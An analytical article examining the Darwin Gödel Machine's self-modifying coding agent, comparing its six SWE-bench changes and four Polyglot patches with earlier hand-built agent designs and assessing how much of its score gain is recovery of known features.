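| Search with limited output | SWE-agent | May 2024 | 18.0%, against 15.7% without search commands |
| Shortened history | SWE-agent | May 2024 | 18.0%, against 15.0% with full history |
| Retry after a rejected edit | SWE-agent | May 2024 | No separate measurement |
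| String-replacement edit | Aider, then Agentless | By July 2024 | No comparison with overwriting files |
| Majority vote among patches | Agentless | By October 2024 | No comparison with a single patch |
| Choice of patch by existing tests | Agentless | By October 2024 | 27.0%, against 25.7% with a vote alone |
| Choice of patch by generated tests | SpecRover, then Agentless | By October 2024 | 32.0%, against 27.0% without them |
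| Prompt to reproduce the bug first | Anthropic's two-tool agent | October 2024 | No separate measurement |
| Insertion at a line number and undo, as separate commands | Anthropic's two-tool agent | October 2024 | No separate measurement |

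## The Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench: its starting agent and its six changes

The first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine used almost none of the features in that table. It ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a shell tool, an editor and one short prompt. The best agent from the SWE-bench run differed from it by six changes. Zhang and colleagues print the code of all six as diffs, which list added and deleted lines, so readers can compare each change with the hand-built agents of 2024.

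### Anthropic's editor with parts removed

The starting agent handled a task in a single conversation. The prompt contained the project's location, the text of the issue, a description of how to run the project's tests, and a request to solve the problem by changing the files. It left out the suggested steps in Anthropic's prompt, such as reproducing the bug first.

The shell tool takes one command as its input. Its description follows Anthropic's line by line, with the same advice on escaping characters, internet access, installing packages, long output and slow commands, and the same `sed` example for viewing part of a file. So although the editor worked only on whole files, the starting agent could already use the shell to view selected lines, or to change a few with `sed` or a short Python script.

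The editor's description also shares most of its text with Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic's editor | Starting agent's editor |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Custom editing tool for viewing, creating and editing files" | The same, with one more comma |
| State | Persists between calls | The same |
| Viewing a file | Numbered lines, all or a chosen range | Numbered lines, always the whole file |
| Viewing a folder | Files that are not hidden, two levels deep | The same |
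| Creating a file | Fails if the file exists | The same |
| Long output | Cut off and marked `<response clipped>` | The same |
| Path | Absolute, with the example `/repo/file.py` | The same |
| Changing a file | String replacement, or insertion after a given line | Overwriting with complete new content |
| Undo | Reverts the last edit | Absent |

Someone almost certainly adapted Anthropic's text, because the two descriptions share wording down to the example path. Anthropic's description goes on to explain string replacement, but the adapted one ends with a new line: "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." This line names two of the missing features, so a person or model reading the code for possible improvements would have seen them.

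The cut-off for long output matters more in the adapted editor than in the original, because a model overwriting a file can copy only the lines it has seen. If the editor cut off a long file, the model would have to read the rest through the shell first or risk deleting it.

The agent's own files were short enough to avoid this problem. The diffs show that its main file started with 203 lines and its editor with 155, so completely rewriting either would have taken roughly 2,000 tokens. Many files in SWE-bench projects are much longer, so the crude editor hindered the agent less when it modified itself than when it worked on the benchmark.

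### How the program picks a parent

The run lasted 80 iterations, two at a time, and each iteration produced one new agent. The outer program begins an iteration by choosing a parent from the archive. Its rule combines the parent's benchmark score *a*, written as a fraction, with *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code:

- *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5)))
- *w* = *s*/(1 + *n*)

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight *w* divided by the sum of all the weights. Take an archive with three agents:

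| Agent | Score | Working children | *s* | *w* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 4% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 51% |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 45% |

C scores ten points lower than B but is almost as likely to be chosen as a parent, because it has no children yet. If B had a second working child, its weight would fall to 0.090, below C's.

In this range, the weight rises much more steeply than in proportion to the score, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as roughly proportional. An agent at 40% gets 5.7 times the weight of an agent at 20% with the same number of children. The choice is therefore sensitive to luck. A score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. If B had happened to score 50%, its chance of being chosen in this example would have been 66%.

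Every agent keeps some chance of being selected for further modification. Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than the agents they were modified from.

### From a failed task to a new version

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 analyzes each parent agent's logs and proposes the next feature, using a fixed prompt that people wrote. The parent, running on Claude, then implements the feature. Zhang and colleagues give these details in their appendix, but in the main text they write that each parent analyzes its own logs and proposes the feature itself.

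For the diagnosis, o1 receives the agent's code and the record of one failed task: the issue, the log of the attempt, the patch, the private tests used to grade the patch, and the test results. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, rather than a fix for that issue, and to write it up as if a user had reported it as an issue.

A better editor may help the parent carry out a proposal, but it does not help o1 decide what to propose. The model and instructions used to choose a feature are the same in iteration 80 as in iteration 1.

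o1's proposals could in principle leak hints about how the private tests work. The agent never sees these tests while it solves a task, but o1 does, and the tasks o1 diagnoses come from the benchmark that scores the next version. None of the six changes contains code for a particular task, so there is no sign of a direct leak.

An agent's earlier changes to itself can help it carry out later proposals, because the same Python class handles both benchmark tasks and self-modification, with a setting that selects between them. For example, a version that gains a string-replacement command can use it the next time it edits its own code.

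The new version then goes through the staged tests on 10, 60 and up to 200 tasks. According to the task lists in the appendix, the first 10 all come from Django. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Of the last 140, 118 come from Django and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The full set of 200 covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of the tasks concern Django.

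### The six changes

The table lists the changes in the order they appear in the appendix. The names in the last column refer to commands and parameters, which a model must spell exactly when it calls a tool.

| Change | Closest earlier design | Names shared with Anthropic's editor |
|---|---|---|
| Retry if a patch is empty or changes only tests | Reflexion retried whole attempts, but without this check | None |
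| View of a range of lines | SWE-agent and Anthropic's editor | `view_range` |
| String-replacement edit | Aider, Agentless and Anthropic's editor | `str_replace`, `old_str`, `new_str` |
| Summary of an overlong conversation | SWE-agent shortened old output in another way | None |
| Several patches and a choice among them | Agentless | None |
| Earlier attempts shown in the prompt | Reflexion | None |

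**Retry.** After an attempt, the new code lists the files the patch changes. If there are none, or if all are test files, it restores the project to its original state and starts a new conversation with a note about what went wrong. It makes at most three attempts. An empty patch can never solve a task, so a retry uses more computation but cannot turn a success into a failure.

The agent's check for test files is crude. It treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends in `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder called `tests`. The outer program usually tested the agent on these two projects, and they supplied all of the first 60 tasks. Astropy, however, keeps its tests in folders deep inside the package. The check would count a patch that changed only those tests as a change to the source code, and it would do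 the same for a leftover script called `reproduce.py`.

**Viewing part of a file.** The editor's `view` command gains an optional `view_range` parameter, a pair of line numbers counted from 1. A second number of −1 means the end of the file. Anthropic's editor has a parameter with the same name, format and meaning for −1. The agent could already print a range of lines through the shell, so the change only made this more convenient.

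**String replacement.** The next change removes the overwriting command and adds `str_replace`, which takes an `old_str` and a `new_str`. As in Anthropic's editor, the old text must occur exactly once. Otherwise, the model gets an error that shows whether there were no matches or several. The evolved agent can no longer overwrite an existing file with its editor, because `create` still works only for new files. To rewrite a file completely, it has to use the shell.

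The diffs contain a probable trace of the older method, which overwrote whole files. The agent modified the main file and the editor's own file before it had string replacement, and both files lost their final line break. This often happens when a model rewrites a whole file. The next existing file that the agent modified, after it had string replacement, kept its final line break.

**Summarizing a long conversation.** The starting agent stopped with an error when a conversation became too long for the model. The new code catches this error, asks the model to summarize everything except the last two messages, and continues from the summary. SWE-agent had already handled this problem with less computation by shortening old command outputs throughout the run.

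The summary request in this change may itself fail, because the text to be summarized comes from a conversation that was already too long. In that case the code keeps only the first message and the last two. A comment above the function describes tool results as unchanged, but the code passes on only the blocks marked as text from older messages, so results that the model received in a structured format would be lost without being summarized. The agent wrote new unit tests for each of its first three changes, but the diffs contain none for this one or the next two.

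**The agent now collects up to three valid patches and chooses one**, instead of stopping at the first. It runs the project's existing tests on each patch, then passes the issue, the patches and the test reports to a function that picks one. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as using another model to evaluate and select the best solution. The agent is still limited to three attempts, so each invalid patch leaves one fewer to choose from.

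Agentless had done something similar on a larger scale, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's version lacks Agentless's reproduction tests. This limits it because a project's existing tests usually pass even with the bug present. They can detect a patch that breaks something, but a patch that breaks nothing and fixes nothing can get a perfect score.

**Learning from earlier attempts.** The last change adds the earlier valid patches, with their test scores and reports, to the prompt for each new attempt. The prompt asks the model to address the limitations of those patches or try a different approach. The change also makes the agent choose the patch with the highest test score, using the selection function only to break ties for that score.

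In 2023, Reflexion used notes on a failed attempt to guide the next one. *DARS* (2025) describes a hand-built coding agent that returns to an important decision in an earlier attempt and takes a different action after seeing the results of that attempt. It appeared in the same year as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it shows that human designers were pursuing the same idea but not who had it first. *DARS* also notes that agents that try a task several times had mostly relied on random sampling. Independent samples have the advantage that a mistake in one does not influence the others, whereas a model that has just read a wrong patch may repeat its error.

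### Selection code that was there from the start

The starting code already included the function that the best agent later used to choose among patches, so this ability was less of a discovery than the list of changes suggests. In the diff for the first change, the retry, an unchanged line near the top of the main file imports the function, `score_tie_breaker`, so the import was there before any of the changes.

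The same holds for the test routines. The code that collects several patches calls `get_regression_tests` and `run_regression_tests`, which find and run a project's existing tests, but none of the six diffs defines them. Both routines belong to the class in the agent's main file. Git, which produced the diffs, gives each version of a file an identifier computed from its contents. The main file had the same identifier after the retry change as it did just before the agent began to collect several patches, so it did not change in between. The retry change did not add the routines, so they must have been in the version that people wrote, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their code repository as the main implementation of the initial agent.

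The starting agent did not use this code when it solved a task. Its main function sent one prompt to the model and then ended. Its behaviour was as bare as the paper describes, but its files already contained most of the parts of a selection system: functions to find the tests, run them, turn the report into a score and choose between patches. The run added the loop that generates several patches and passes them to these functions.

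Writing this loop took some understanding of the existing code and deserves credit, but it is a different achievement from thinking of patch selection and building it. The function's name alone suggests the idea, and o1 was given the agent's code when it looked for improvements. A bare start usually has the advantage that any feature absent at the beginning must have come from the run, but that advantage does not apply to this feature.

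The final change relied on human code more specifically. It restricted `score_tie_breaker` to breaking ties, as its name already implied. The previous version of the agent had used the function to choose among all valid patches and had only logged their test scores.

### Recall or invention

Recall is by far the most likely explanation for the two changes to the editor. A model that had never seen Anthropic's tool might well have thought of replacing one passage with another, and `old_str` is a natural name for the old passage. But it is much less likely to have also made `view_range` a pair of numbers with −1 for the end of the file.

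Anthropic's documentation shows the editor, under the name `str_replace_editor`, in use with the same October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote the patches. Anthropic's remark about a built-in format suggests that it trained the model to use this editor. If it did, Claude did not need to remember a published description. By March 2025, outside developers also knew the method. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, described exact string replacement as a trick that Anthropic had been using in its own products for some time.

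The starting code also helped by keeping Anthropic's names for the remaining parts of the tool, such as `path` and `file_text`. A model given half of a familiar interface is likely to complete it in the familiar way. The match in names is therefore strong evidence that the design was not new, but weaker evidence of what the model would have written in a scaffold that looked nothing like Anthropic's. An experiment could test this by using unfamiliar names in the starting editor.

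The run arguably did more than reproduce the known tool. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents in the archive implemented finer-grained editing in very different ways, with very different scores, and the version that survived had to do better than these alternatives. But string replacement may have won partly because Claude had practiced it. If so, the search identified the editor that suited this model best, as Anthropic's own tests had done earlier.

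The other four changes share no names with a published tool, and each differs in detail from its nearest predecessor. The check for patches that change only tests has the least obvious precedent, but it is a small safeguard that an engineer might add after reading a few logs of failed runs. The remaining three are sometimes simpler and sometimes less reliable than the solutions hand-built agents already had for the same problems. The code was new, but it would be hard to call any of these changes a new technique.

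The diffs also don't show where each idea came from. A feature could have come from o1's analysis of a failed task, from Claude as it implemented the proposal, or from the instructions that people wrote for the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues have released the models' output logs, so in principle one can trace each change to the proposal that led to it. For the workflow changes, that would be better evidence of originality than the finished code, because if the instructions mentioned retries or multiple attempts, the credit would belong to the run's designers.

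The run recovered only some known features. None of the six changes adds a syntax check on edits, a dedicated search command, a test that reproduces the reported bug, or an instruction to write such a test. The final agent also still lacked undo and insertion by line number, which people had left out when they adapted Anthropic's editor.

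## How much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench gain is recovery

Most of the six changes followed known designs, but the code alone does not show how many of the 30 points they account for. One rough check is to compare the gain with the score that a hand-built agent had already reached with the same model. Let *S* be the starting agent's score, *F* the evolved agent's score and *H* the score of a hand-built reference agent. Then:

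recovered share = (*H* − *S*)/(*F* − *S*)

The share is 0 if the hand-built agent was no better than the starting agent, 1 if it matched the evolved agent, and above 1 if it did better than the evolved agent.

### Known designs had reached the same level

Zhang and colleagues chose OpenHands as their reference for SWE-bench. On 16 April 2025 it was the highest-scoring open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, and it used the same October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the 200 tasks from the self-modification run, the starting agent scored 20.0%, the evolved agent 50.0% and OpenHands 51.0%. OpenHands therefore scored 31 points above the starting agent, and the evolved agent gained 30, so the recovered share is 31/30, or about 1.03.

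With Anthropic's two-tool agent as the reference, the share is 29/30, or 0.97. This figure is rougher because the agent's 49% comes from all 500 tasks. The 200 tasks may be slightly harder, since OpenHands scored two points lower on them than its 53% on the full set. If Anthropic's agent also scored two points lower, its share would be 0.90. Results for individual tasks are public, as the comparison in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* shows, so anyone could count how many of the 200 tasks Anthropic's agent solved.

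The answer is very different with a weaker reference. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists a run with the same model that solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified and cost only $67 in total.

| Reference agent | Tasks | Score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same 200 | 51.0% | 1.03 |
| OpenHands | All 500 | 53.0% | 1.10 |
| Anthropic's two-tool agent | All 500 | 49% | 0.97 |
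| Agent on the Princeton leaderboard | All 500 | 38.0% | 0.60 |

OpenHands is the most suitable of these because the question is what human designers could already do, and because only its score comes from the same tasks. At the end of December 2024, Amazon Q Developer Agent and devlo ranked above it on the public leaderboard, but neither was submitted with an explanation of how it worked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evolved agent still falls short of the best closed systems.

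### Why a share near one is weaker evidence than it looks

The formula equals 1 + (*H* − *F*)/(*F* − *S*). Lowering the starting score increases the denominator, which moves the share closer to 1 even if the gap between the other two agents stays the same. For example, if a hand-built agent scores 40% and an evolved agent scores 50%, the gap is ten points wherever the run started, but the share is 0.33 for a starting score of 35%, 0.67 for 20% and 0.80 for zero.

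OpenHands scored one point higher than the evolved agent. With 200 tasks each, the standard error of that difference is about five points if the scores are independent, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in the evolved agent's favour to 11 points in OpenHands' favour. The same sampling error gives the recovered share a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.4.

Even an exact share of 1 would not mean that every point came from a known feature, because two agents can reach the same score in different ways. Anthropic's agent had a prompt with suggested steps and made one attempt at each task, while the evolved agent had no such steps but made up to three attempts. Half of the evolved agent's gain might come from better editing and half from the extra attempts, while Anthropic's agent might gain just as much from its editor and prompt. The two could also solve different tasks, as OpenHands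 and Anthropic's agent did.

The share does support the narrower conclusion that, with this model, the run did not take the agent clearly beyond what published designs had already reached.

### The same two scaffolds with other models

Zhang and colleagues also ran the starting agent and the evolved agent with two other models, on the same number of tasks:

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain (points) |
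|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The three starting scores are within sampling error of one another. This is surprising for the two Claude models, because the newer one does much better on this benchmark in other scaffolds. Anthropic reported 49.0% for the October 2024 model and 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extra computation, according to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a secondary account of the two releases. The most likely explanation is that the starting scaffold held both models back so much that the stronger one could not use its extra ability.

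A small experiment with a different bare agent gives some support to this reading. In *Enhancing Claude 3.5 Sonnet Reliability on SWE-bench Verified*, a piece of university coursework, Sheoran ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the shell-only mini-SWE-agent with a one-sentence prompt. It solved 10 of 50 tasks, or 20%. Faulty edits were the most common failure, and in several cases the model deleted large sections of code it should have kept. In one Django task it removed all the functions for checking email addresses. An agent that overwrites whole files runs a similar risk. But the sample is small and nine tasks ended in errors, so the match with the starting agent's 20.0% may be partly a coincidence.

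With a good scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the evolved agent or better. Anthropic reported a score of 63.7% on 489 of the 500 tasks. On all 500, the model would have scored between about 62% and 65%, depending on how many of the other 11 it solved. The evolved agent scored 59.5%, with a margin of error of about seven points, which could account for the difference.

Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) describes another simple hand-built agent. Augment, a company that sells coding tools, copied the general design of Anthropic's agent and added a publicly available planning tool. It ran the agent several times on each task and used OpenAI's o1 to pick the majority solution from the resulting patches. This method scored 65.4% on the full benchmark. Augment estimates that combining several attempts adds 3 to 8 points, so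 a single attempt would probably have scored between 57% and 62%.

| Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks | Score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent | 200 | 59.5% | |
| Anthropic's agent, without extra computation | 489 | 63.7% | 1.10 |
| Augment's agent, with a choice among attempts | 500 | 65.4% | 1.15 |

The evolved scaffold therefore let Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform at roughly the level of a simple hand-built agent, which is a real achievement for a scaffold tuned with an older model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent also beat the starting agent by 40.5 points. The search selected the agent for its scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this lead can't be a product of that selection, which helps to rule out luck as the main cause of the original gain.

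The result for o3-mini fits the explanation less well. If the starting scaffold had been its main obstacle too, its gain would probably have been larger than ten points. Zhang and colleagues give no score for o3-mini in a hand-built scaffold, so it is unclear whether the model had reached its own limit or the evolved scaffold suited it badly. A poor fit is plausible because Claude had probably been trained with the type of editor that the run restored. Vibe Kanban, which developed an agent around Claude 4 Sonnet, also says that Anthropic had fine-tuned its model to use the agent's two tools, and got its best results after removing custom tools. o3-mini, an OpenAI model, would not have had this training. A study that tested only o3-mini would have reported a much smaller gain.

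### What remained when the improved agents made no changes

Even if the run produced only known features, it could still show that agents get better at modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three variants of the procedure. In the first, the unchanged starting agent wrote every modification, but the archive still collected improved agents and changes could build on one another. The second always modified the highest-scoring agent. The third had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code.

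| Version | Writes the change | Starts from | Best score | Agents able to edit code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The selected parent | Any archived agent | 50.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
| Fixed modifier | The starting agent | Any archived agent | 39.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Greedy choice | The selected parent | The best agent so far | 39.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |

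The version with a fixed modifier is the most informative about recovery. It gained 19 points, almost two thirds of the full system's 30, although no improved agent modified the code. Once o1 had diagnosed a failure and proposed a feature, an agent that could only overwrite files could evidently write many of the useful changes. This makes sense because the agent's own files were short.

The full system scored 11 points higher than the fixed modifier, which is about 2.2 standard errors if both scores come from 200 tasks. The percentages of working agents correspond to 41 out of 80 for the full system and 26 out of 80 for the fixed modifier, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. We would expect both results if better editing tools helped the agents modify themselves. A known feature, such as string replacement, could make self-modification more reliable as easily as a new one.

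These standard errors account for chance variation in individual tasks and modifications, but not between searches. Each version ran only once on SWE-bench. A successful early change can influence everything built on it, so a second run of either version might end several points higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three times, but only on Polyglot.

The full run also cost more than twice as much as the runs with a fixed modifier or no archive. Part of the extra cost came from its success, because agents that can edit code are tested on more benchmark tasks and better agents tend to cost more to run. However, the comparison gave each version the same number of modifications but not the same budget. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stagnates. They report that the run with a fixed modifier made its gains early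 and then slowed, which suggests that more money would not have helped it much, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's benchmark score often does not match its potential to produce better descendants. So a fixed modifier that scored higher than the starting agent would not necessarily have written better modifications.

Without an archive, the best agent scored 23.0%, three points above the starting agent and 27 points below the full system. The three-point difference is within sampling error, so self-modification produced no clear gain when the system could not return to an earlier version. A bad change could damage the agent that had to make the next one. The archive let the full system recover from such changes.

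Greedy choice scored almost the same as the fixed modifier, 10.3 points below the full system. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that it helps to keep weaker agents available as parents. The gap is again about two standard errors from single runs. (A score of 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200, so a few tasks probably returned no result.)

The ablations provide good evidence that an automatic search can add useful features to a bare agent, and moderate evidence that improved agents make better modifications. The published instructions for o1 strengthen the first conclusion because they don't mention string replacement, retries or choosing among several patches. The models had to identify the need for these features from the logs, the existing code or their training.

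### Better editing or more attempts

The evolved agent could edit files more precisely and try each task up to three times. Retrying can raise the score without improving any single attempt, but it costs more. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

Extra attempts entered the agent in two stages. The first of these changes repeats an attempt only if the patch is empty or changes nothing but tests. Its possible effect is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose a share *q* of attempts ends without a valid patch, and a share *v* of the valid patches is correct. One attempt then succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*v*. With up to three attempts, the probability of success is (1 − *q*³)*v*, provided the attempts are independent. The score therefore rises by a factor of 1 + *q* + *q*². For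 a starting score of 20%, this gives:

| Attempts without a valid patch | Valid patches that are correct | Score with up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 22% |
| 30% | 29% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 35% |
| 80% | 100% | 49% |

The last row is the theoretical maximum, where all of the starting agent's failed patches were invalid rather than wrong. In practice the gain from retries would be smaller than the table suggests, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Retries could explain half of the 30-point gain only if at least half of the starting agent's attempts had produced no valid patch. In Sheoran's test of the shell-only agent, 4 of 50 patches were empty. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent may have submitted empty patches more often, and the actual number would be in the logs of its benchmark runs.

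A later change made the agent collect up to three valid patches and choose one. Augment's estimate of 3 to 8 points is a reasonable guide to the value of this change. Anthropic similarly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 6.6 points, from 63.7% to 70.3%, using parallel attempts and a ranking step. If the evolved agent gained 3 to 8 points from the change, it would have scored between 42% and 47% without it. The editor, the retries after invalid patches and the summaries of long conversations would then account for the other 22 to 27 points. However, both estimates come from a stronger model, and the evolved agent generated fewer patches than some of these systems and used its own method to choose among them.

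Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on Polyglot and tested it on SWE-bench. Its changes included making up to three attempts, with the test results from earlier attempts added to the prompt. It scored 24.5%, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, a difference of about one standard error. This also suggests that a loop of attempts is not enough to reach 50%, but the evidence is weak because the agent's test commands were meant for short exercises and may have worked badly in large projects.

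Better editing therefore most likely produced the largest part of the gain. Refining the editing tools further seems to add little. Augment tried variations on string replacement and on the shell tool, and none improved its score.

Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of the best agent's ancestors and point out an early agent, number 24, that led to a burst of further improvements. Even exact scores would not reliably show how much of the gain is recovery. Six changes that add 30 points contribute five points each on average, while the standard error of a difference between two agents tested on 60 tasks is about nine points. Each change's contribution also depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, choosing among several patches may do little for an agent that rarely produces a correct one, and much more once its editor works.

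### The missing control

A direct test would restore the editor by hand, giving the starting agent line-range viewing and string replacement. It would run this agent first with no other changes, then with up to three attempts per task. Running the original editor with and without the extra attempts would also show whether the better editor and the extra attempts reinforce each other.

Zhang and colleagues have published the system's code, and their paper contains the changes needed for each version. They estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $350. At that rate, 200 tasks would cost about $1,200.

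| Editor | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites whole files | 20.0% (reported) | Untested, up to $3,500 |
| Views line ranges and replaces strings | Untested, about $1,200 | Untested, up to $3,500 |

All three missing tests together would cost at most about $8,200, whereas the original run cost $22,000 and took two weeks. They should use the same model and tasks. It would also be worth repeating them, because results vary even when the agent doesn't change. Augment describes its agent's results as highly unstable between runs, and Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found differences of up to 1.2 points in single-attempt scores when the same model came from different cloud providers.

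The nearest existing substitute is Anthropic's own agent, which scored 49% with one attempt per task. Restoring the editor might bring the starting agent close to that score, but Anthropic's agent also had a more detailed prompt and additional editing commands, which may have helped.

If restoring the editor alone brought the score to around 45%, most of the gain would come from a feature that people had removed from a published tool. A score around 25% would mean the workflow changes did much more than the comparison with hand-built agents suggests. With 200 tasks per version, the difference between these outcomes would be easy to detect.

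The share of the gain that is recovery would also affect whether the run was good value. Zhang and colleagues argue that automatic self-improvement may be efficient because leading hand-built agents require expensive specialists. For the editing tool, though, it would have been much cheaper to have an engineer copy Anthropic's published design. The argument is stronger for problems where no such design exists, but a run that starts without a well-known tool does not test that case.

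## The Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, where 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. The first agent again had a shell and an editor that overwrote whole files, but this time one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved the exercises and another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the modifications. This weakens the link between the benchmark and self-improvement, because the score measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the next modification depends on how well it works with Claude.

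### A smaller gain on the full benchmark

New agents attempted 10 exercises as a basic check and then up to 50 more. On these 50, the score rose from 14.0% (7 exercises) for the starting agent to 38.0% (19 exercises) for the evolved agent. Zhang and colleagues then tested both agents on all 225 exercises, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the 50 exercises.

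The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably no easier than the rest. The evolved agent's drop of 7.3 points most likely comes from selection, since it was the best of up to 80 agents on those 50 tasks. If just five agents had a true success rate of 30.7% and independent results, the best score among them would average about 38%. The changes may also suit these tasks a little better than others, since the proposals came from failures on the benchmark. The 50 tasks contain only 38 different exercises, because some appear in several languages, such as "wordy", which appears in four.

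The full benchmark includes the 50 exercises from the search. If both agents solved as many of those as before, the starting agent solved 25 of the other 175 (14.3%) and the evolved agent solved 50 (28.6%). The difference is more than three standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search three times on Polyglot and report a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, which is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50 exercises. The search seems to reach this level fairly reliably, which the single run on SWE-bench could not show. But each score is that of the highest-scoring agent in its run, so averaging the three does not remove the upward bias from selecting that agent. On the full benchmark, the expected score is closer to 31% than to 41%.

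The variants of the procedure ranked in the same order as on SWE-bench. The best score was 28.0% when the starting agent wrote every change and 30.0% when the procedure always modified the best agent. Without an archive, it stayed at 14.0%. The full system's ten-point lead over the variant in which the starting agent wrote every change is only about one standard error on 50 exercises, although the three full runs make it less likely that the lead came from a lucky search. That variant again achieved more than half of the gain, even though no improved agent wrote code.

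### Four patches

The appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* prints four changes that led to the best Polyglot agent:

| Change | Type | Closest earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three attempts, with test results from earlier ones | Extra attempts | Reflexion |
| Line ranges, string replacement, insertion and undo | Restored basics | Anthropic's editor |
| New position for inserted text | Repair of the previous change | Anthropic's editor |
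| More detailed test reports | Extra attempts | Reflexion |

The agent can make more than one attempt at a task. After each attempt, the scaffold runs the tests in the project folder and stops if they pass. Otherwise it restores the original files and starts a new conversation, with a summary of the test results in the prompt. If no attempt passes, the agent submits the last one. The grading tests are hidden, so the tests the scaffold runs are presumably ones the model wrote.

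The summary leaves out the earlier code, so the model is asked to improve on a solution it can no longer see. The agent from the SWE-bench run, by contrast, put its earlier patches in the prompt. The later change to the test reports adds error messages, the names of passed and failed tests, and some fixed advice, such as to deal with runtime errors first, but it still does not show the code. As on SWE-bench, people had written some of the necessary parts in advance. The starting file already contained a table of test commands for each language.

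**The editor** regained all the main functions that people had removed from Anthropic's version, including insertion and undo, which the SWE-bench run never restored. The restored commands have Anthropic's names, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. Claude wrote this change too, so it probably recalled them again. The new editor also kept the command for overwriting a file, which the SWE-bench agent had removed.

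The next patch addressed a mistake made earlier in the same run. The first version of `insert` placed new text before the given line, while Anthropic's places it after. The patch switched to Anthropic's convention but still rejected line 0, which Anthropic's editor uses for the start of a file. As a result, the agent could no longer insert text above the first line, which it could do before the patch.

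None of the four patches is clearly a fix for how o3-mini used its tools. The closest thing to one came from Zhang and colleagues themselves, who added a passage to o1's instructions for Polyglot about tool definitions, which tell a model what inputs a tool accepts. The passage explains where certain fields belong and forbids `minItems` and `maxItems`, two settings that limit the length of a list. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench used both in its definition of `view_range`, so evidently a tool that worked with Claude could fail with o3-mini.

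### Almost no gain with Claude

Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the evolved agent on the full benchmark with two Claude models as well:

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the improvements generalize beyond the model used in the search. Sakana AI similarly describes them as general improvements in agent design rather than "model-specific tricks". The Polyglot results do not support this. Each Claude model solved about three more exercises out of 225 with the evolved agent, while the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points if the runs are independent. The true effect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anything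 from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10. It is very unlikely to be as large as the gain with o3-mini, because the two gains differ by about 2.6 standard errors. The evidence for general improvements comes from SWE-bench, where the evolved agent gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold also scored slightly higher than o3-mini in the evolved one, 32.0% against 30.7%. The difference is too small to rank the two, but switching from o3-mini to Claude would have raised the score about as much as 80 rounds of self-modification did. Claude was already part of the system, since it wrote the changes.

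The gains with Claude may be small partly because a better editor matters little in short exercises. If so, o3-mini's gain would have come mainly from the extra attempts. An agent that solves 14.2% of exercises per attempt, makes three independent attempts and always recognizes a correct solution will solve 1 − (1 − 0.142)³, or about 37%. That is more than the 30.7% that o3-mini reached, so extra attempts could explain its whole gain. But the same calculation gives 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached only 33.3%.

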